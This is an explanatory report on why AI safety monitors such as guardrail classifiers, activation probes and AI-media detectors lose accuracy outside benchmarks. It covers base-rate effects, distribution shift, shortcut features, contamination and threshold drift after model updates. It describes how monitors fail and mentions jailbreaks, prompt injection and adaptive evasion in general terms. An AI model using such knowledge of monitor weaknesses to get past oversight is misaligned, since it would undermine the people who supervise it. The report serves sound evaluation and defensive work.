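# Why safety monitors lose accuracy between benchmark and deployment

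## What is a safety monitor, and what does its test score mean?

A safety monitor automatically scores content for harm, forgery or quality so that someone can act on the score. The content may be the inputs or outputs of an AI system, or media and text from elsewhere. Music services use monitors to find AI-generated songs, and AI companies use them to stop chatbots from helping people build weapons or break into computers. Developers usually report a monitor's accuracy on a curated test set, which is a fixed collection of examples whose correct labels they already know. Accuracy often falls in deployment, where the inputs include recompressed images, edited text, other languages, odd spellings and very long documents.

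Some of the apparent drop in accuracy occurs because harmful requests are rarer in deployment than in the test set. Suppose half of the test set is harmful, but only one in ten thousand real requests is. If 99% of a monitor's flags are correct on the test, about 99% of its flags can be wrong in deployment, even though it misses harmful requests and flags harmless ones at the same rates in both places.

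### Four kinds of monitor

Media and text detectors judge whether a machine made a recording, an image or a piece of writing. The streaming company Deezer has run one on new music since January 2025. *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) describes software that looks for artifacts that generative models leave in audio. These artifacts are usually inaudible to people and rare in real recordings. Deezer tags albums that contain AI-generated tracks and keeps those tracks out of its recommendations.

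Prompt classifiers, also called guardrail models, read text going into or out of a language model and label it safe or unsafe. Many are language models themselves. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 guardrail models with between 110 million and 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a prompt classifier to help block answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*).

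An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. These are the numbers the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes a text. Since the model computes them anyway, running a probe takes very little extra computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google used their findings when it deployed probes on its Gemini models.

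Reward models score how good a response is. People, or another AI, compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers train the model so that the gap between its two scores predicts the choice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses, the probability that response A is chosen over response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. A response with a one-point lead has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one with a three-point lead has a 95% chance. Developers use these scores to train language models to produce higher-scoring responses. They also use them in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

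### From score to action

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a student asks Claude about a laboratory reaction, a probe continuously scores the exchange as Claude writes its reply, averaging over recent tokens so that one odd word cannot set it off. If the score stays below a threshold, the student sees the answer. If it goes above, a larger prompt classifier that uses more compute scores the question and reply together. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and refuses if the result is too high.

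Both scores are log-odds, a scale on which 0 means even odds of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3. The combined score is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.80, which corresponds to a 31% probability of harm. The student gets an answer if the refusal threshold is 0 and a refusal if it is −1.

The probe's threshold can be loose, because a false alarm there only uses some extra computing. In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic onward, and fewer than 1 in 100 of those exchanges ended in a flag. A false alarm at the refusal threshold denies a user an answer, so developers set that threshold more carefully. In several experiments, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds at which a classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted sum of missed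 attacks and false alarms on a validation set, with the heaviest weight on false alarms. Both methods base the threshold on a particular dataset, so it may suit later traffic less well. Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

### What each measure counts

Here is a benchmark of 2,000 requests, half of them harmful, and what a made-up monitor does with them at one threshold.

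| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 10 (false positives) | 990 (true negatives) | 1,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. Together, these two rates are the monitor's operating point. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 900 of 910, or 98.9%.

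Two common metrics combine these figures. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.94 here. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The monitor classifies 90% of harmful items and 99% of harmless items correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 94.5%.

Each threshold produces a different table, and AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, combines them into one number. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. If three harmful items score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful item scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5. Reward models are commonly tested with a similar measure, accuracy on preference pairs, which is the share of pairs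 in which the better response scores higher.

The choice of threshold can greatly change a monitor's scores, as results from Harsh and colleagues show. Qwen Guard, a prompt classifier from Alibaba, labels prompts as safe, unsafe or controversial. When the researchers counted "controversial" as unsafe, its recall was 84% and its precision 69%. When they counted it as safe, precision rose to 89%, but recall fell to 47%, moving Qwen Guard from first to tenth place on recall. On their benchmark, those figures imply an FPR of about 46% with "controversial" counted as unsafe and 7% with it counted as safe.

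A monitor's summary score, such as overall accuracy, can also improve while the monitor gets worse at the threshold someone would use in deployment. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that classifiers were more accurate overall when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. But with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, one safety classifier caught 13.8% of unsafe items with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

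### When harm is rare

In live traffic, the made-up monitor might see 1,000,000 requests, of which 1 in 10,000, or 100, are harmful. Its recall is still 90%, so it raises 90 true alarms. Its FPR is still 1%, so it also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless requests. Fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. In the last column, the FPR drops to 0.05%, which is about the share of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged in its trial.

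| | Benchmark, FPR 1% | Live traffic, FPR 1% | Live traffic, FPR 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 10 | 9,999 | 500 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 0.9% | 15.3% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% | 95.0% |

Accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, rises on live traffic while precision falls sharply. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. For this reason, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) treats accuracy alone as insufficient for judging a safety predictor.

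A base rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for some harms. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI compares detecting such messages to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 study by Bar-Hillel.

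The general rule is short. If π is the base rate, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR).

The odds that a flag is right equal the odds of harm before the flag, π/(1 − π), times the ratio of recall to FPR. For half of all flags to be right, that ratio has to reach (1 − π)/π. When π is 1 in 10,000, the ratio must be 9,999, but the made-up monitor's is 90. With recall at 90%, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.009%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on predicting violent crime, derives a similar bound and points out that it applies to both neural networks and human judges.

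The rule can change which of two monitors is the better choice. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), an ensemble of AI-image detectors had 9.4 times the false positive rate of the detector AIDE-PROGAN, though the published figures imply that the ensemble caught slightly more fakes. If 1% of images are AI-made, AIDE-PROGAN's precision is 57% and the ensemble's is 13%.

F1 has a related weakness. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, 54.7% of the samples are unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.71. Eight of the 14 models scored lower than that. The researchers rank models by recall because they consider missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content. That is defensible when comparing single mistakes, but it doesn't account for a monitor that raises thousands of false alarms for each correct flag. At Qwen Guard's implied FPR of 46% and a base rate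 of 1 in 10,000, about one flag in 5,500 would be correct.

That last figure is probably too pessimistic, because a benchmark's harmless items may be harder than ordinary traffic. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, point out that designers of deepfake-call tests often pick harmless cases that resemble attacks, but that the formula should use the FPR on the harmless cases people send in practice. OpenAI likewise warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests do not represent average traffic.

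A monitor with low precision can still be useful. Using the same error rates, 90% of attacks stopped and 1% of legitimate calls interrupted, Ho and colleagues calculate a precision of 47.6% when 1 call in 100 is an attack, 8.3% at 1 in 1,000 and 0.9% at 1 in 10,000. They argue that whether 8.3% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Many false alarms are acceptable if an alarm triggers a callback before a large bank transfer, but not if it blocks routine calls. They also suggest checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to be more common.

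A second monitor has a similar effect. Among the 10,089 requests that the made-up monitor flags, harm is 90 times as common as in the original traffic. If another monitor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, precision after both would be about 45%, though recall would drop to 81%. Real monitors tend to make mistakes on the same items, so the gain is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from a probe and a prompt classifier agreed less than scores from two prompt classifiers, which makes a probe a better addition to a prompt classifier than a second prompt classifier.

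Some measures stay fixed when the base rate changes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves this for macro recall, which is the same as balanced accuracy when there are two classes, and shows that precision and F1 can change. (It also warns that two different formulas are called "macro F1" and that their results can differ by as much as 0.5.) AUROC is stable too, so it is useful for comparing monitors across datasets, but it is a poor guide to how many alarms will be false. An example in *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, has an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision, which summarizes precision across thresholds, of 0.32. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that neither AUROC nor average precision is best in every case, and that anyone who cares about recall should measure recall.

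### Distribution shift

The monitor's error rates, held fixed so far, often change because the data changes. A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build or test a monitor and the data it meets later. If x is an input and y is its true label, harmful or harmless, then p(x) is how often each input appears, p(y) gives the base rate, and p(y|x) is the probability that a given input is harmful.

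In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between input and label stays the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes this as a change from p(x)p(y|x) to q(x)p(y|x). In a clear example, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalized badly to long ones, even though a request for malware is just as harmful at the end of a long document as on its own. Compression, rewording and translation are usually covariate shifts too. Recall and FPR can both change, and you can't tell by how much from the old test score.

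Label shift is a change in p(y) while p(x|y), what harmful and harmless items look like, stays the same. The move from a balanced benchmark to rare harm is one example, and the growth of AI-generated music on Deezer is another. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that AI-generated tracks were about 10% of deliveries in January 2025, some 10,000 a day. By June 2026 they were more than half at peak, with nearly 90,000 a day. Deezer says its detector misses about 2 AI tracks in 1,000 and flags fewer than 1 genuine track in 10,000, though it does not name the test behind these rates. If these rates held throughout, missed tracks rose from about 20 a day to 180 with no change in the detector. Precision would have been above 99.9% at both dates, because AI music is common and the FPR is tiny.

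González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) show in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that measured recall and FPR carry over under label shift, which they call by its older name, "prior probability shift". However, the probability of harm that a given score indicates changes with the base rate. A score that correctly indicates a 99% probability of harm on a balanced benchmark indicates about 1% when the base rate is 1 in 10,000.

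Concept shift changes p(y|x), usually because someone revises the rules about what is acceptable. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and sorted them into four levels of risk. A policy change gave 10,000 of those posts a different label, though their text stayed the same. A monitor that had reproduced the old policy perfectly would have dropped to 80% accuracy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports the same problem with images, where existing monitors often recognized risky pictures but did not reliably follow a changed rule about them. González and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest kind of shift, since a monitor cannot learn the new rules without new information. Lu and colleagues provide that information by relabeling a library of past cases that their system consults,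 so they don't have to retrain it.

Different shifts often occur at the same time. González and colleagues give the example of Twitter doubling its maximum message length to 280 characters in 2017. This changed the inputs, while the share of favorable opinions about a politician could have been changing for unrelated reasons.

### Ordinary variation and adaptive attack

Messaging apps compress photographs to save bandwidth, so a detector of fake images has to work on compressed ones. An attacker who adapts to the detector poses a different problem, because they can try one change after another and keep whatever works. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines the difference for image classifiers. Corruption robustness is a classifier's average chance of a right answer when changes like those found in natural images occur at their real-world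 frequency. Adversarial robustness is its performance under the worst small change, tailored to that classifier. If a monitor catches 999 of 1,000 equally common versions of a harmful request, its average is 99.9%, but an attacker can still succeed by finding the one it misses.

Progress on one problem need not carry over to the other. The probe designs that helped Kramár and colleagues with long inputs did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The two problems are also tested differently. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack their system and counted the serious vulnerabilities they found, which came to one in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours.

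This report mainly covers ordinary variation and discusses evasion only in general terms. The two can be hard to tell apart, since the same misspelled word can come from a hurried typist or from someone checking which spellings get past the monitor. A test that includes misspellings as often as they occur in real messages measures how well the monitor handles ordinary typing errors. Its score is at best an upper bound on how well the monitor would do against someone trying to evade it.

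## Why does held-out test data overstate accuracy on new data?

A held-out test set consists of examples that developers keep out of training but draw from the same sources as the training data. It can reveal that a monitor has only memorized individual examples, but not that it has learned the quirks of those sources, because the test examples have the same quirks.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) shows this gap in a detector of prompt injections, which are text that tries to override an AI system's instructions, often from inside an email or web page that the system reads. With the same training settings, the detector scored 100% on a held-out random tenth of its data, but 75.5% on a test made up mostly of attack types withheld from training. In the random split, 70% of the test examples began with the same 50 characters as a training example.

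### How a monitor learns a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with harm. Safety datasets make shortcuts easy to learn because many of them contain only one class. Suppose a developer combines 10,000 harmless office emails with 10,000 attacks from an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. Most of the emails open with a greeting, but few of the attacks do. During training, the classifier quickly reduces its errors by putting a heavy weight on greetings.

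The developer then tests the classifier on a random fifth of the data. The emails in that fifth also open with greetings and are harmless, so the classifier scores close to 100%. In deployment, it lets through an attack that begins "Dear team" and flags a message from someone who has forgotten a password.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether activation probes learn shortcuts like this. Each probe trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset, then scored above 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, usually scored above 95%, so the test required little understanding of harm.

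The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts from two of the datasets, the probes flagged no more than 17% of them, so they had been reacting largely to the form of the sentences. The probes also flagged many harmless questions that contain violent-sounding words. They had learned something easier than recognizing harm, although the underlying language models could recognize it. When the researchers asked the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time.

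### Leaving out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much a held-out score overstates performance on an unfamiliar dataset. The study uses 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), prompt injections, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary emails and questions. Fomin merged two similar password datasets for testing, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones, and six contain both.

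The monitors are linear probes, which multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results. Fomin evaluated them with five-fold cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation. Five-fold cross-validation shuffles the prompts into five parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. LODO trains a probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset.

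| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a harmless prompt outscores a harmful one rises from 0.4% on held-out test data to 8.8% on new data. The official test splits included with some datasets predicted accuracy on new data no better than cross-validation did, giving an AUROC of 0.997. Using a larger model didn't help either, as Llama-3.3-70B had a leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) score of 0.910.

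The loss in accuracy varies greatly between datasets. On the six with official test splits, the gap ranged from 1.2 points (97.9% against 96.7%) to 25.4 points (94.5% against 69.1%). AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, but the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 91% of those in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench. It also caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in the output of software tools, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none. Cross-validation did not predict this difference, since both probes scored above 0.99.

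Single-class datasets don't account for the whole gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes. Some of the fall in AUROC may come from how Fomin calculated it. LODO trains a separate probe for each excluded dataset, so the pooled AUROC compares scores from different probes. The accuracy figures for single datasets avoid this problem but depend on a fixed threshold.

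LODO can also overstate accuracy if the training data includes a dataset similar to the excluded one. When Fomin excluded AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, the probe caught 71% of their prompts overall, but it caught only 45% when both were excluded. This may help explain why a guardrail model for web agents in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) lost only 2 to 3 points on a domain excluded from training. The researchers conclude that the model learned patterns of compliance that carry over between domains. That may be right, but all five domains belong to the same benchmark, so any quirks they share were still in the training data.

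### What the probes rely on

Fomin also looked for the shortcuts themselves, using a sparse autoencoder, which converts a model's activations into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and people can interpret many of them. A simple classifier using these features identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The activations available to a safety probe therefore contain plenty of information about a prompt's source.

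To find features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin defined the retention of feature j as

r_j = min over i of (w_j^(−i) / w_j),

where w_j is the feature's weight after training on all the data, and w_j^(−i) is its weight after training without dataset i. If a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data and 0.06 without one of the datasets, its retention is at most 0.03. One feature in the study had a retention that low, even though it was much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones and so would have looked reliable.

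Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that definition, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it rises from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

A feature can have low retention and still be related to harm. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama depended on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all of the password-extraction attempts. A feature that recognizes such attempts would lose its weight without Mosscap, even though it detects a real attack. Deleting all 14 features changed AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Wang and colleagues' rewritten prompts are stronger evidence of cause because they changed the content and kept the form.

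Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving more weight to small datasets, balancing the classes or types of attack, deleting the shortcut features, and training the system so that it could not tell the datasets apart. None closed the gap, and their effects on the LODO result ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

The largest loss came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one injection dataset but fell by 34 on another, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Removing the dataset directions should have helped if the activations encoded a prompt's source and its harmfulness separately. The two kinds of information seem to overlap, so removing one damages the other.

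More varied training data may help somewhat. On Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 8% or 29% of HarmBench, depending on which harmful dataset they were trained on. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets, caught 43%.

### Contamination

Benchmark contamination occurs when test examples, or close copies of them, are in a monitor's training data. Many developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders often look for contamination by comparing scores on public prompts with scores on newly written ones.

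In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Of the new prompts, 135 were labeled harmful and 10 harmless. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points. Young suggests that contamination may be responsible, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it.

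The two sets have different proportions of harmful prompts, which distorts a comparison of accuracy. Young's totals imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, or 38%, compared with 7% of the new ones. Even without contamination, a model that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Recall is a fairer comparison, and the published figures are enough to estimate it. The ranges below reflect uncertainty about how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model judged correctly.

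| Guardrail model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
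| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but its recall may not have fallen. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy dropped only a little, but it was low to begin with. The model caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and flagged 34% of the harmless ones.

The three best models were much worse at catching harmful prompts in the new set than in the public one. Contamination could explain this, but so could harder prompts. Young describes the public prompts as openly harmful and the new ones as needing more understanding of context. Some of the new prompts may not count as harmful under the definitions the models learned. Those labeled harmful appear to include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and a customer's plea to return a purchase after the deadline. Young reports that annotators agreed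 closely on the labels, but the guardrail models may not have been built to apply the same standard.

If the new prompts were simply harder, similar models should have lost similar amounts. Qwen3Guard-8B lost more than the other two leading models, but its recall on the new prompts was only about 7 to 14 points below theirs, and Young puts the margin of error for a set this small at about 8 points. The study shows that a high score on public prompts may not carry over to other prompts, but not that contamination is the reason.

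Contamination is easier to study when the training data is public. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 prompt-injection detectors and examined the training data of two. One of these, PIGuard, was trained on 1,116 examples from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a simulation of AI agents doing tasks such as banking and travel booking.

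BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found none of the test half in PIGuard's training data. The 95.1% comes from the test half alone, and including the training half raises it only to 97.9%. PIGuard did well on the unseen attacks because the same process had produced both halves and placed them in the same kinds of document.

PIGuard had trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks in the output of software tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of those it had not. With only nine attacks in the second group, the small difference means little, but there is no sign that training on the text helped. The training data for Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had no detectable overlap with either, but it did include instructions planted in documents and tool output,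 the same form as the test inputs. Checking a benchmark for copied examples is therefore not enough, since a monitor can also benefit from training on data of the same form.

### When the definition of harm changes

A very low score can also mean that a monitor was designed to detect something else. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a prompt-injection detector from ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, and 0.000 on a new one. The paper attributes the difference to memorization. But when Fomin tested the same detector, it caught none of the plain harmful requests, 74% of jailbreaks and all of the password-extraction attempts. A harmful request doesn't have to contain an injection, so the detector may have been tested on the wrong task.

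Many guardrail models take a written policy as part of their input, so a company can change the rules without retraining them. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by comparing five guardrail models with the general-purpose models they were made from. The comparison used a familiar safety policy and a financial services policy with rules on matters such as impartiality and confidential information. The table shows F1 for deciding whether a prompt is unsafe.

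| Guardrail model | Familiar policy: guardrail | Familiar policy: general model | Financial policy: guardrail | Financial policy: general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

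The researchers report a drop of more than 24 points on unseen policies, but the largest drop in this table is 19 points, for ShieldGemma-2B. Their results also include a 24-point drop on the harder task of naming which rule a prompt breaks, where Llama-Guard-3-1B fell from 0.32 to 0.08 on a benchmark with both familiar and new rules. F1 also depends on how many prompts are unsafe, so comparing two models on the same prompts is more informative than comparing one model across datasets.

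On the financial prompts, the general model did better in four of the five pairs, which suggests that safety training had made the guardrail models less adaptable. The Llama-Guard-3-8B pair is weaker evidence, because its general model also did better on the familiar policy. But the guardrail models were better at naming the broken financial rule in four of the five pairs. Some of the difference may also come from high thresholds for flagging a prompt. ShieldGemma-2B raised almost no false alarms on the financial prompts but missed 52% of the violations, so a lower threshold might have caught more of them.

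A training experiment gives clearer evidence of overfitting. Training Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model, on the familiar policy raised its F1 for naming the broken rule from 0.17 to 0.80 on that policy but lowered it from 0.19 to 0.02 on the financial one. In ordinary training, the policy is the same in every example, so a model can learn another shortcut, which is to predict the label from the prompt alone and ignore the rules.

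The proposed remedy, Augmented Policy Training, varies the policy so that this shortcut stops working. For some examples, the researchers delete one to five harm categories at random and renumber the rest. For others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrites or adds a rule so that a previously safe prompt becomes unsafe. The same prompt then appears with different policies and sometimes different labels, so the model has to use the policy to classify it correctly. The altered examples doubled the training set from 24,096 to 48,192.

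| Llama-3.2-1B | F1, familiar policy | F1, financial policy |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary safety training | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The small model outperformed Llama-Guard-3-8B on the financial policy. The gain did not come from the larger training set, since duplicating the original examples gave an F1 of only 0.67. Deleting categories and rewriting rules were both necessary, because deleting alone gave an F1 of 0.77 and rewriting alone produced a model that flagged everything.

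The new method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B. Ordinary safety training lowered its F1 on the financial policy from 0.81 to 0.75, and the new method raised it to 0.80. The researchers also used 800 other examples from the financial dataset to validate their models during development, so the policy was not completely new to the project.

Other studies also find that monitors depend heavily on the policies used in training. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a model trained with ordinary supervised learning on the most permissive of five image policies classified every image as safe. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding written policies to the training data raised a small guardrail model's score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark with similar policies, but raised it much less on two other benchmarks.

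## Why can a fixed threshold fail while the ranking stays good?

A monitor can keep ranking harmful items above harmless ones and still start raising many more false alarms or missing many more attacks, because the ranking depends only on the order of the scores and the threshold is a fixed number. If every score rises by the same amount, the order stays the same but more harmless items score above the threshold.

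Suppose the scores of harmless items follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a given mean and standard deviation (sd). For a threshold T,

FPR = 1 − Φ((T − mean)/sd),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With a mean of 0 and an sd of 1, a threshold of 2.326 gives an FPR of 1%. If every score rises by 1, the threshold is only 1.326 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and the FPR is 9.2%. If the mean stays at 0 but the spread of harmless scores grows by 30%, the distance shrinks to 2.326/1.3 = 1.79 standard deviations, and the FPR is 3.7%. Both changes together raise it to about 15%.

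The table also includes harmful items, whose scores have a mean of 3 and an sd of 1. The last column gives recall after the developer moves the threshold to bring the FPR back to 1%.

| Change in the scores | AUROC | FPR | Recall | Recall with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1.0% | 75% | 75% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 0.98 | 9.2% | 95% | 75% |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% | 75% |
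| All scores stretch by 30% around the harmless mean | 0.98 | 3.7% | 89% | 75% |
| Only harmful scores fall, by 1.5 | 0.86 | 1.0% | 20% | 20% |

When every score falls by 1, false alarms almost disappear, so user complaints won't reveal that the monitor now misses 63% of attacks instead of 25%. Lowering the threshold by 1 restores the original error rates. No threshold can do that in the last row, because the two groups have moved closer together. Catching 75% of attacks there would mean accepting an FPR of 20%.

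The same upward shift in the scores of harmless inputs multiplies the false positive rate (FPR) more when the threshold is stricter. If those scores are normally distributed, a rise of one standard deviation multiplies the FPR by about 5 if it started at 5%, by 9 if it started at 1%, and by 18 if it started at 0.1%, the rate at which Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds. The same arithmetic applies to any monitor that compares a score with a threshold, including detectors of AI-made audio.

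### Replacing the model under a probe

An update to a language model can move the scores of an activation probe trained on it, even if the prompts stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this shift in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes on sets of 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. Then they swapped in the updated language model and kept the old probe and threshold.

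They did this for 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters, and tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases. For each case, they averaged over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. They say a probe "fails closed" if its FPR at least doubles and "fails open" if its FPR falls to half or less.

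The largest rise in FPR, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing Mistral-7B, a base model that continues text, with the version trained to follow instructions. On a million harmless requests, that is about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cases.

| Update | FPR after ÷ before | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
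|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-trained | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-trained | 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruction-trained | 1.6 | 37% | 43% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
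| OLMo-2-7B, last step of its training | 1.06 | 83% | 84% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

(The first ratio is 17.4 and not 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from the separate random divisions.)

The fifth row closely resembles the made-up case in which every score falls by 1. Recall dropped by half, but AUROC barely changed. That update also changed settings for how the model handles word positions and long texts, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

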